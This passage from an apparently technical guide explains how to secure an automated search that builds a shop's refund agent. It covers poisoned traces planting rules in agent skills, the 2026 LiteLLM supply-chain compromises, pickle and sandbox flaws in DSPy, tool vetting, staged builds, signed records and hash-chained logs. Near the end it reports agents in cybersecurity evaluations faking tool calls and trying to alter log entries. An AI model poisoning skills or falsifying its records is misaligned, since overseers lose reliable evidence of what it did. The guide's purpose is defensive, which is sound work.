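*SkillPoison* also raises doubts about how widely the two August attacks work. Its researchers made 36 attempts to plant behaviours with PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack. The skill-learning systems rejected 24, kept part of the behaviour in nine and wrote all of it into a skill in only three. PoisonedEvolution failed in all nine attempts on Trace2Skill, where it had earlier succeeded in 369 of 600. But when the researchers used it to plant SkillPoison's more innocent-looking behaviour, it reached 93.55% on one task. Models may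 be better at refusing lessons that look harmful, but that would do little to protect the shop, because generosity with refunds looks like good service.

### Require support from independent customers

Optimizers reasonably give more weight to lessons that recur, so their operators need to check that the repeated evidence comes from independent sources. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* reports a pilot of a "provenance-diversity gate" for this purpose. The gate promotes a pattern only if it has support from at least three users and three clusters of related contributors. It rejects patterns that one source dominates and penalises records with very similar text.

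In the pilot, all 25 poisoned patterns reached a skill without the gate, and none did with it. The gate also accepted the one honest pattern in the test, which had support from five sessions. Both results are weak evidence. All the records behind each poisoned pattern came from a single cluster, and the researchers assumed that the gate already had information about which records belonged together. A gate that rejected 80% of honest patterns would still accept a single one 20% of the time.

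**Fake accounts.** An attacker with three convincing accounts can satisfy a rule of three, and three records were enough for PoisonedEvolution. The rule mainly adds work for the attacker, and the shop can add more by restricting whose support counts. It might count only customers who paid for an order at least 90 days ago, and group accounts that share a card or address, as it does for tickets. Random selection also helps, because the attacker has to file about 460 extra requests, spread over several accounts, to get an average of three records into a sample of 100 from the month's traces.

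Comparing the text of records is a poor substitute for knowing who sent them. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method can reliably tell copies from independent confirmation if it sees only the reports. In an experiment with language-model agents, Bara used a similarity filter to group reports by apparent source. Changing how the reports were expressed changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while a fourfold change in their true ancestry changed it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero.

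Real customers may not be independent either. If someone posts a template for refund claims on a forum, three strangers may send it in good faith, with no cards or addresses in common. The text comparison might help here, as long as they don't reword the template.

Once a rule is in the skill, the agent follows it, and its new traces look like fresh support for that rule. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* warns of this loop but covers only one round of learning, so the size of the effect is unknown. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) describes the same problem in memory shared by several agents, where an agent that restates a belief it has retrieved adds agreement but no evidence. The shop can avoid this by recording which version of the agent produced each trace and never counting a trace as support for a rule that version already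 had.

A rule of three also discards genuine lessons that appear in too few customers' traces. The table gives the chance that a lesson has enough support, assuming that each trace comes from a different customer and that the optimizer notices the lesson whenever it appears.

| Share of requests that reveal the lesson | At least one customer in 100 traces | At least three customers in 100 traces | At least three customers in 300 traces |
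|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 8% | 58% |
| 2% | 87% | 32% | 94% |
| 5% | 99% | 88% | Almost 100% |

Common lessons survive, but most rare ones are lost. Using 300 traces recovers many of them but also makes an attack easier, since about 150 extra requests would then put an average of three into the sample. The loss is greatest in small systems. Ma and colleagues' trial had eight users. If each had a 20% chance of revealing a lesson, three or more would reveal it only about 20% of the time.

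The shop can queue a lesson that falls short for an employee to approve or reject, rather than delete it. The queue may be short, since SkillOpt's skills needed few edits.

Louck's design for agent memory is stricter because no number of untrusted records can add up to a trusted one. A payment that depends on untrusted text needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a bank, or fresh approval from the user. When Louck removed the confirmation route, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

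The two approaches suit different kinds of lessons. Three customers might be enough to teach the agent that people often mistype order numbers. A rule about when to pay a refund should also require a clause in the refund policy and a manager's approval, even if 30 customers appear to support it.

### Restrict which parts of a trace can become instructions

Anything2Skill shows by accident how much this restriction can matter. One of its two input modes learns only from what the user wrote and rejects one-off tasks that reveal no lasting preference. When Ying and colleagues gave this mode their 65 poisoned traces, it produced skills from only seven (10.8%). The harmful actions were in the agent's turns, which this mode ignores. The other mode, which reads the whole trace as a document, produced skills from 27 of the same traces (41.5%).

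Most of the seven that got through presented the harmful action as a way to recover from errors, which resembles a reusable procedure. The low rate doesn't mean that user turns are safe, because Ying and colleagues hadn't designed their traces for this mode, and an attacker who knew about it would put the lesson in the user's words. For the refund build, the restriction would have the opposite of its intended effect, because the user is the customer.

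Learning only from the agent's turns isn't safe either. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, ordinary requests led the agent to state the attacker's rule in its own words before following it. Without that step, the attack success rate fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. An agent's summary of a customer's message therefore deserves no more trust than the message itself.

Louck applies this principle by having software outside the model label each record according to the channel it arrived through. Anything that the agent or a tool derives from an untrusted record keeps the untrusted label, however harmless the new text looks. In Louck's main benchmark, the attacker had 192 attempts with each of four methods, and none produced a forbidden action. The guarantee depends on the initial labels being correct, and it covers actions such as payments but not biased answers.

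If its rules were applied literally, the system would label almost every lesson in the refund build untrusted, because every trace begins with a customer's message. The shop can avoid this by using ordinary code to extract the facts that the shop controls. For one trace, the code might report that the order was 45 days old, the limit was 30 days, the agent paid the refund, and the recorded decision was to refuse it. The optimizer can learn from these facts that the agent overlooks the time limit, without reading the customer's message.

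Some things can be learned only from the customer's wording. The agent may not realise that "it came in bits" means damaged, and it can't learn that from order records. The shop could let the optimizer use messages for a separate skill that only interprets requests and writes replies, with ordinary code keeping that skill out of the step that decides whether to pay. A poisoned message could still make the agent misread a claim, so the payment tool needs its own check of the order record.

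### Link every rule to the records behind it

Deleting a poisoned trace doesn't delete what the optimizer learned from it. Ying and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. The attack succeeded on 17 when the agent was given the poisoned trace, and on 10 when it used skills made from such traces. After the researchers deleted the traces, the skills still caused 8 successes, hence their figure of 80% persistence. SkillX stores its skills separately, so the deletion didn't change them, and the 2 lost successes may only reflect chance variation in how the model selected skills.

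The experiment counted a success when the agent's router, which chooses a skill for each task, picked one that a judge and a list of suspicious patterns identified as harmful. No agent carried out the harmful action, so the experiment shows that bad skills remain available but provides less evidence of the damage they would do.

Other kinds of stored text have the same problem. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that summaries, cached outputs and skills can remain after their source is gone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that recovery has to cover everything that investigators can trace to the bad record. The shop can do this only if each rule lists the traces that support it.

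*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes using such a list to withdraw every summary that used a deleted record, then rebuild each one from the remaining records. The benchmark treats this as an idealised best case because its lists are complete. A real optimizer may read 100 traces and write one paragraph, and its own account of which traces influenced that paragraph could be wrong.

The cautious solution is to link each rule to every trace that the optimizer had read, but then a few deletions can wipe out most of the skill. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) measured this cost for agent memory. If a stored item depends on $f$ sources and the system deletes a random share $p$ of all sources, the chance that the item survives is about

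$$(1-p)^f$$

With more than 100 sources per item, deleting 1% of the sources erased 74.8% of the derived memories. A rule that depends on only five traces would survive the same deletion about 95% of the time.

Trace2Skill, by Ni and colleagues, uses separate analysts, which can keep the lists short. If the analysts can't see one another's traces, each draft has exactly one source, and ordinary code can attach that source's ID. The merging stage then has to report only which drafts went into each rule, which leaves an employee much less to check. The same IDs let the shop count independent customers.

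Each entry should also include the traces that contradict the rule, the optimizer version and the exact edit, as *When Experience Becomes Instruction* recommends, and nobody should be able to alter it afterwards. If seven customers support a rule and the shop discovers that two of the accounts were fake, it can rewrite the rule from the other five traces and keep it. If the rule had only three supporters, including the two fake accounts, the shop would withdraw it until traces from more customers supported it.

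## Isolating the search software and vetting the tools it may select

The caps on tickets, the pinned judge and the lists of traces behind each rule all depend on software. An attacker who controls the machine running that software can switch them off or falsify their results.

The machine that runs the refund build would be worth attacking for reasons other than getting a refund. It holds keys for the models that serve as agent, optimizer and judge, stores 100 tickets with customers' messages and orders, and can write to the place from which the shop releases its agent. It also runs a lot of code that nobody at the shop has read, including the search software's dependencies and, in a method like that of Hu and colleagues, the candidates.

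Thieves can easily turn model keys into money. A search that tries 48 candidates on 100 tickets runs the agent 4,800 times, so its keys need a high spending limit, and a thief's requests can look like part of the search.

An intruder can also tamper with the build, which changes the agent it produces. Stealing the shop's keys and its customers' data doesn't affect which candidate wins, but adding a few points to candidate B's total makes it beat candidate A, and no unexpected bill alerts anyone.

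### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, lists it as a dependency of DSPy. An engineer who installs DSPy therefore also gets LiteLLM, perhaps without noticing. The security firm Integrity360 says MLflow and several agent frameworks also depend on LiteLLM.

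On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public Python package index. They probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. According to the security company CloudSEK, LiteLLM's system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it automatically received the copy that attackers had tampered with. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers then appear to have used stolen credentials to upload their packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the official release process.

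The source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival library, points out that anyone who reviewed only that code would have seen nothing wrong.

Version 1.82.7 carried the malware in one of LiteLLM's existing files. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run in programs that never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, where many programs keep their model keys. It then encrypted this data and sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's.

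Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's figure is about 40 minutes, which its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), repeated in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure deserves more weight than LiteLLM's. A team checking its own machines should use the widest window, which comes from LiteLLM's advice and covers installs up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload at 10:39.

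PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The package normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. At that rate, it would get about 260,000 over the period PyPI measured. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning they took the newest version. The number of victims is harder to estimate, because one automated system may install the same package many times a day.

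CloudSEK later published a much larger count of more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 CI/CD pipelines (automated systems for testing and releasing software, not agent pipelines). CloudSEK, which sells monitoring for this kind of exposure, calls the figures "reconstructed exposure" and warns that they don't prove that every company listed was breached. The data also cover Trivy and KICS, another tool that attackers compromised in the same campaign. Since 434,000 is more than three times PyPI's download count, most of these pipelines must have encountered the malware some way other than a PyPI download, such as through Trivy or a stored copy of LiteLLM.

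LiteLLM responded with a new release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October, an attacker still published a malicious version. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this second compromise to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally made public in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key.

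The key gave access to an experimental platform for running coding agents. LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token so that the agents could propose code changes, and that token belonged to the owner of its GitHub organization. The attacker took the token in October and used it to steal two engineers' tokens. The attacker then pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started a release with one identity and approved it with another. LiteLLM said its system "built, signed and published" the malware, so checking the signature would not have helped.

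That platform is a good warning for anyone setting up a search, because it was an experiment that ran agents and had a credential far more powerful than it needed.

The October version stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and the container images stayed up almost an hour longer. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the cloud security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen Amazon cloud credentials to check which AI models were accessible. As of 26 October, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

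### Whether anyone tampered with a search

All these accounts describe the theft of credentials. None reports altered scores, prompts or search results in either incident.

This offers little reassurance, because companies that had installed the packages were looking for misused keys, and a changed score leaves no trace in a cloud provider's logs. Underhill (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems*, reports that the March malware also installed a backdoor that regularly contacted the attackers' servers for more code to run. The attackers could therefore have done more than steal credentials on any machine that interested them. LiteLLM also passes messages between DSPy and the models, so a malicious version could change a judge's reply before the search program reads it.

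These attackers, however, had little reason to tamper. To change a build profitably, they would have had to learn what it was for and how the finished agent handled money, whereas a stolen model key is worth much the same wherever it comes from. An attacker targeting one particular shop would have more reason to tamper.

If the shop finds that it ran a search on an infected machine, it should revoke every key the machine could read and reinstall the machine from scratch. Incomplete revocation contributed to both incidents. Jensen and Wang describe the master key from May, and CloudSEK attributes the Trivy compromise to a leaked token that its owners had replaced but not fully revoked.

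The shop should also discard any pipeline that the machine produced after the infection, because reading the prompt can't rule out that someone changed a score. A new search might cost about $48, as with FLOWBOT, which is less than paying an engineer to spend a day inspecting the old pipeline.

### Waiting before installing anything new

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would easily have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. A refund build runs once a month and seldom needs a library released the day before, so the shop loses little by waiting.

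If everyone waited, fewer people might run into the malware and report it. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Mozilla.ai's article repeats AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that people discovered the malware only because a bug in it crashed a machine. But outside researchers also scan new packages for PyPI, and they don't need customers to install the packages first. Malware that they miss for longer than three days will get past the cooldown.

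Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises teams to combine them with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

PyPI's other main recommendation for application developers is a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package and a hash of each package file, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. This protects a build from unexpected updates, but an engineer who refreshed the lock file on 24 March while the malware was available would have recorded the malicious version in it. The shop therefore needs the cooldown as well.

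### Flaws in the search tools

An attacker can sometimes exploit flaws in ordinary search software instead of using a malicious package. Several known flaws in DSPy's software involve pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions chosen by whoever wrote the file. Loading a stranger's pickle file therefore amounts to running a stranger's program with all the permissions of the person who loads it.

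DSPy recommends JSON for saving a pipeline's state alone, such as its instructions and examples, but it always saves whole programs with pickle. Its loader for whole programs now raises an error unless the developer sets `allow_pickle=True`.

This setting prevents accidents, but it doesn't inspect the file. The example of loading a whole program in DSPy's *Tutorial* omits the setting, so a developer who copies the example will get the error. The quickest way past the error is to add the setting without thinking about who wrote the file. The loader also compares the installed package versions with those recorded when the program was saved, but it only warns about a mismatch.

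The refund build could end up with pickle files by accident. The tutorial recommends pickle when the state contains objects that JSON can't store, such as dates, and order records contain many dates. If the shop converts them to plain text before the search begins, it can keep using JSON.

Search programs cache model replies on disk to avoid paying twice for the same call. DiskCache, a popular package for this, has a weakness that NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists as CVE-2025-69872. Versions up to 5.6.3 use pickle by default, so anyone who can write to the cache folder can run code in the program that reads it. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists its own copies of the package, including 5.6.3, as vulnerable (*CVE-2025-69872*).

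The flaw applies to DSPy. According to DSPy's documentation, its disk cache uses a DiskCache component called FanoutCache, and the cache uses pickle unless the developer chooses otherwise. The shop should turn on the optional setting `restrict_pickle=True`, which limits what the cache will load to model responses, numerical arrays and any types the developer has approved.

The flaw may not matter much on a private machine, since someone who can write to the cache folder can often do worse things already. It matters more in a search because candidates may run code. A candidate that runs under the same account as the search program can write to the cache, and the search program will later execute what it wrote. The same problem arises between engineers who share a cache folder.

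Restricting pickle doesn't stop an attacker from planting a false reply, because a forged model response is the same kind of object as a real one. An attacker with write access to the cache could replace the judge's stored verdict on one of B's replies. Candidates therefore need to run under an account that can't write to the cache, and the shop should start each build with an empty cache, although it will then have to pay again for the first call of each kind.

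DSPy's PythonInterpreter component lets an agent write and run Python code inside a sandbox, which is meant to isolate the code from the rest of the machine. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-12695* (2025), the sandbox's settings were too permissive, and attackers could steal sensitive files when an agent used this component and accepted user input. A refund agent that calculates partial refunds in Python would meet both conditions, because every ticket contains a customer's message.

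The flaw may be worse during the search than after release. A released agent might run on a machine with few sensitive files, while the search machine has all the tickets, the reference answers and the keys.

**Image and audio fields.** OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists CVE-2026-72742, another flaw that exposes files. If the value of an image or audio field is the path of a file on the machine, DSPy can read that file and include its contents in a message to the model. An attacker receives the contents only if they control the model endpoint, the address to which DSPy sends its messages. A team can prevent this by allowing connections only to its usual providers, though it should still check its version of DSPy against the advisory.

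The table sets out what each of these flaws requires and how the refund build can limit the damage.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved program in pickle format | Someone at the shop loads the attacker's file | Code runs with that person's permissions | Save the state as JSON; load no pickle files from outside |
| CVE-2025-69872, DiskCache up to 5.6.3 | Write access to the cache folder | Code runs in the search program | Restrict pickle; give candidates a separate account |
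| CVE-2025-12695, DSPy's PythonInterpreter | Influence over the agent's input | Sensitive files | Keep keys and answers off the machine that runs candidates |
| CVE-2026-72742, DSPy's image and audio fields | Control of the model endpoint | Files from the machine | Allow connections only to approved endpoints |

Updating helps only with flaws that someone has found and fixed. The measures in the last column also limit the harm from flaws nobody has reported yet. For example, a candidate can't leak a key if the key is kept out of the environment where it runs.

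### Why a high score says little about a tool

The search may also choose among tools and skills from outside the company, such as the refund build's public skill.

Agents are poor judges of whether a tool is safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that agents failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time and created or reused vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. A scored search may do even worse, since it can adopt a tool without checking whether it is safe.

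The score doesn't measure whether a tool leaks data. A public tool could read photos of damaged goods accurately and, once in every 1,000 calls, also send the order record to its publisher. The agent's decision would be the same either way, so the ticket would still count as solved.

If the agent calls the tool once per ticket, the chance that a candidate gets through all 100 tickets without a single leak is

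$$(1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

After release, at 15,000 requests a month, the tool would leak about 15 records a month. The full search of 4,800 runs would produce about five leaks if every candidate used the tool, but none would lower a score. Someone watching the machine's outgoing connections could catch them. A tool triggered by a particular date or phrase might leak nothing during the search.

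Selecting by score can even help the attacker. A publisher who wants the search to adopt a malicious tool has an incentive to make it work well. If the malicious tool raises a candidate from 71 solved tickets to 75, the search will choose it over a harmless tool that raises the candidate to 73.

The search should choose only from a list of tools that a person has approved. Before adding a tool, the reviewer should read its code and the full description that the model will receive. The team should then keep its own copy of the exact version reviewed, so that the publisher can't change it later. Automated scanners can help with a long list, but Luo and colleagues' poisoned skills got past them.

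Next, the reviewer can run the tool on invented orders, on a machine that blocks and records every outgoing connection. The reviewer can also leave a fake key among the files. A tool for reading photos has no reason to open it, and if anyone tries to use the key, the shop knows that it leaked. This test is less effective against malware that can detect when it is being tested.

Some tools run on the publisher's servers, so the shop can't read their code or keep a copy, but it can limit what it sends them. A photo-reading service needs the photo, but not the customer's address or the rest of the order. If a remote tool can't work without private data, the shop has to either trust the publisher as it trusts its model providers or do without the tool.

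After the search, the shop can remove the winning candidate's tools one at a time and score the candidate again without each one. If the score barely moves, the tool should go, because it adds risk for no measurable benefit. With 100 tickets, this test is too weak to detect a small benefit, so the shop will sometimes remove a tool that helped a little.

Tools that the optimizer writes also need review, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose it writes a tool that posts a product photo at a public URL so that a customer can see it. This is harmless for product photos, but a later candidate may reuse the tool to share an order summary, which would make the customer's shipping address public. The reviewer should therefore approve each tool for a stated kind of data, and ordinary code should reject anything else.

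### Separating the build into stages

Any single precaution can fail, so the shop should also ensure that no process has an internet connection, private data and the power to release an agent all at once. One way is to split the build into stages and give each stage only the access it needs.

| Stage | What it does | Network access | Private data and keys | What it can write to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
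| Fetch | Downloads packages, tools and skills without running them | Package indexes and approved publishers | None | A store of downloaded files |
| Install | Sets up the search software from that store | None | None | A disk image |
| Search | Proposes, runs and scores candidates | The model gateway only | Tickets and a temporary gateway token | Candidates and the search log |
| Release | Checks the winner and publishes it | Release storage only | The key to release storage | The released pipeline |

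The gateway in the third row is a separate machine that holds the real model keys. It forwards the search's requests to approved providers and enforces a spending limit for the build. The search's token works only at the gateway and expires when the build ends.

In this arrangement, the fetch stage would normally have skipped the two versions containing the March malware because of the cooldown. If one had got through, the malware might have started during the install stage, where it would have found no keys to steal. It would have started again in the search stage, where it would have had access to the tickets and the temporary token but could not have contacted the attackers' domain.

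During the search stage, candidates should not have access to the cache, the other tickets or the search program's files, just as they have no access to the reference answers. A candidate that needs a model can reach the gateway with its own token. The search program can then detect if a candidate that normally makes three model calls per ticket suddenly makes 300.

The release stage should treat the search's output as untrusted text. It reads a JSON file, checks that the file contains only the expected parts, shows an employee what changed since the last version and publishes the file after approval. It never loads a pickle file or runs a candidate. If the search writes code, somebody has to read that code at this stage, which is another reason to let the search change only the wording.

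The October attack suggests that no credential within reach of the search should be able to change who approves a release. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed the requirement that week to speed up releases. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have removed the requirement anyway, because the stolen token belonged to an owner.

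Malware in the search stage can still alter scores, since the program that calculates them runs there. The release stage can detect some of this tampering by recalculating the winner's total from its saved decisions and a separate copy of the reference answers, using a short script that depends on none of the search packages. This check fails if the malware also changed the saved decisions.

The gateway is also a risk because it holds all the model keys. Many companies use LiteLLM as their gateway. In March, LiteLLM's official container image was not compromised because it pinned its dependencies, but in October the attacker published malicious images as well. A company that uses LiteLLM as its gateway should apply the cooldown there too and set a spending limit on each key with the provider, so that an intruder on the gateway can't raise it.

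## Recording and signing what went into each build

If the refund agent starts making wrong payments in July, the shop will want to know which tickets the June build used, which judge commented on the replies and which candidates lost. If an engineer keeps this in ordinary notes, anyone who can edit them can hide a swapped ticket or a changed score, so the shop needs records that reveal later edits.

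### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one recorded decision from "refuse" to "pay" produces a completely different one. Finding two different files with the same hash should be infeasible.

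If the shop hashes a ticket in June and gets the same hash in September, the ticket hasn't changed. But this check can't be trusted if an intruder can replace both the ticket and the recorded hash.

A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is accurate or that the signer was the key's owner.

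An attestation is a set of signed claims about a file, such as where it came from or which program produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for securing software on its way to users, divides an attestation into layers. The subject identifies the file by its hash. The predicate contains the claims, for example that a certain search program wrote the prompt using a certain list of tickets. The statement ties the predicate to the subject, and an envelope around the statement carries the signature.

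### What each standard guarantees

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. At Level 1, provenance exists but anyone can forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance. At Level 3, the platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from user-defined build steps. In November, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a separate track for writing, reviewing and managing source code.

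For the statement layer, SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, an open framework for supply-chain records. An in-toto statement ties claims to files by their hashes, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe the claims.

Sigstore lets people sign files by logging in with an existing account instead of managing a long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a person checking a signature names the identity they expect and the provider that confirms it. Sigstore also runs Rekor, a public log where a company can look for signatures under its identity that it didn't make.

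The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers a list of file hashes, so it can protect model weights, configuration files and datasets together. The shop has no weights to sign, but it could sign its prompt, skills and settings as one bundle. In 2025, fields for training data sources and hardware were planned but not yet part of the format.

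| Check | What passing it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA Build Level 1 | A description of the build exists | Anyone could have forged it |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | A hosted platform signed the description, and nobody changed the output afterwards | Someone tampered during the build |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | A hardened platform also protected the build while it ran | The inputs contain poison, or an attacker controls the platform |
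| in-toto statement | The claims concern the file with this hash | The claims are false |
| Sigstore signature | Someone using the expected identity signed the file | A thief used that identity |
| OpenSSF model signature | Every listed file matches what the publisher signed | The publisher signed a poisoned pipeline |

Provenance could have exposed the March LiteLLM packages, which bypassed the official release process. According to SLSA, it could also have exposed a similar attack on the company Codecov. The October malware carried a valid LiteLLM signature. If the malicious copy was in a different place, a user who also compared the source location in the provenance with the expected one might have noticed.

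SLSA is an imperfect fit for an automated search because it defines source as material that people wrote or reviewed, and it traces a build no further back than that source. Past tickets would normally enter the build as dependencies, and even Level 3 requires only a "best effort" list of those. Level 3 does require a complete list of external parameters, which are the inputs that a user of the platform sets. The shop should therefore make its choice of ticket list an external parameter and record the list's hash among the dependencies.

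Level 3 also permits a build to call outside services, as the search does thousands of times, but guarantees nothing about them. It forbids one build from changing another's result through a shared cache. Reusing a stored model reply can change the result if a fresh call would have returned something different, which is another reason to start each build with an empty cache.

### A build record for the refund agent

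The record below covers the June build. The details are invented, and the hashes are shortened to eight characters.

```
BUILD          refund-2026-06, started 3 June 2026, 09:00 UTC
STARTS FROM    prompt of refund-2026-05              7c20e9b1
               refund policy                         aa3e5d47
RULE           most tickets solved; stricter candidate wins a tie
BUDGET         48 candidates

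TICKETS        list of 100, from May's 15,000        a91f03de
  ticket 1     source 8841                           5be2771c
  ticket 2     source 2096                           e80a4f13
  (98 more)
ANSWERS        recorded decisions                    0d6c4e88

EVALUATOR      comparison code                       f3371ab0
               judge's instructions                  62c9d05e

MODELS         agent: model P, version 2026-04-18, temperature 0
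               optimizer: model Q, version 2026-05-02, temperature 1
               judge: model R, version 2026-03-30, temperature 0
SOFTWARE       lock file                             b4d81f76
               search program and configuration      19ce6a02
SEEDS          ticket draw 40713; search 1187

TOOLS OFFERED  order lookup                          c5570e9d
               payment tool, test copy               38ab12f4
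               public skill, reviewed copy           d90f6635

CANDIDATES     full text of all 48                   4e17bc80
SCORES         all 4,800                             83f5d2a9
               A solved 74; B solved 71; the rest solved fewer
OUTPUT         candidate A                           2fb960c7
```

Hashing each of the 100 tickets separately shows which one changed, while a single hash for all of them would show only that something had. With separate hashes and source numbers, the shop can also look up one customer later. Recording the seed for the ticket draw lets an auditor repeat the random selection and check that nobody added a ticket. Someone other than the engineer should choose the seed, because the engineer could try thousands of seeds and pick one that gives a draw they like.

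The shop should sign everything above the candidates before the search begins, and the rest when it ends. Otherwise an engineer could see that B lost and then change the selection rule. Signing at the start also exposes abandoned runs. If the engineer runs the search five times and keeps the most generous agent, the log will contain five opening entries.

In SLSA's format, the output is the "subject", and the losing candidates and scores fit under "byproducts". Under SLSA's guidelines, byproducts should not include every intermediate file, but should include those that are useful in an investigation and hard to reproduce. Losing candidates from a random search meet both conditions. The build platform can confirm that the search produced the score file, but not that the scores are right, because the shop's own code calculated them.

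DSPy's state-only file saves a program's instructions and examples, but not its structure, model settings or access keys. When a developer reloads an agent, its tools come from a list in the developer's own code.

This makes the file safe to share but insufficient as evidence. The shop could sign it in June, switch the agent to a cheaper model in July and add a second payment tool in August, and the signature would still be valid. The record therefore also has to cover the model settings and the code, but never the keys.

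Recording the model's name isn't enough by itself either. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use "harness" for everything around the model that makes it an agent. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile programming tasks with one harness and 12% with another. That is a difference of only five tasks, but they report larger gaps elsewhere. On one scientific computing benchmark, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a specialised harness and 6.7% with a general one.

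Gertler and colleagues propose recording what ships, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any important changes during it, and the final state. In the refund build, an engineer who pauses the search to replace the judge would have to record the old version, the new version and who approved the change.

### Chaining the entries of a log

A signature on each entry doesn't stop an intruder from deleting an entry. A hash chain makes deletions and edits visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one. If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, then

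$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here is a log with three entries, using invented hashes of four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June build started with ticket list a91f03de | None | 3fa9 |
| 2 | A solved 74 tickets and B solved 71 | 3fa9 | b07c |
| 3 | The search selected A | b07c | 92e5 |

Suppose an intruder changes B's total to 75. Entry 2 now has a different hash, perhaps 11d8, which doesn't match the b07c stored in entry 3. The intruder can repair the mismatch by writing 11d8 into entry 3 and calculating a new hash for that entry. The chain is consistent again, but its final hash is no longer 92e5.

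The shop can notice this only if it has kept 92e5 somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as a public log like Rekor or a colleague's computer. It should also store the number of entries there, because a log that has lost its last entry is still a consistent chain. The outside copy protects only entries made before it, so the search program should send out a new hash after every round.

A chain can't detect data that was already false when the search program logged it. If a malicious version of LiteLLM changes the judge's reply before the search program receives it, the program will log the false reply and the chain will protect it. A fraudulent ticket causes the same problem, because the log will correctly show that the ticket was in the build but not that it was fraudulent.

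Gertler and colleagues recount that agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026 shared ways to fake their tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. An independent investigation found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any succeeded in the period they studied. A hash chain could have exposed altered entries, but it would have preserved the faked commands.

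Gertler and colleagues recommend recording events where they take effect and comparing the log with independent observations. The refund build's existing model gateway can supply those observations. If the gateway keeps its own hash of every reply, the release stage can compare those hashes with the search log and catch a reply that changed on the search machine. The comparison doesn't work if the same malicious package runs on both machines, which is a reason not to use LiteLLM for both the gateway and the search.

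### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone reports a flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs for that package instead of inspecting every machine. Most SBOMs use the SPDX or CycloneDX format.

Governments have begun to adapt the software bill of materials to AI. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out a general plan in June 2025, which Germany's agency, the BSI, published as *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a voluntary list of minimum elements in seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

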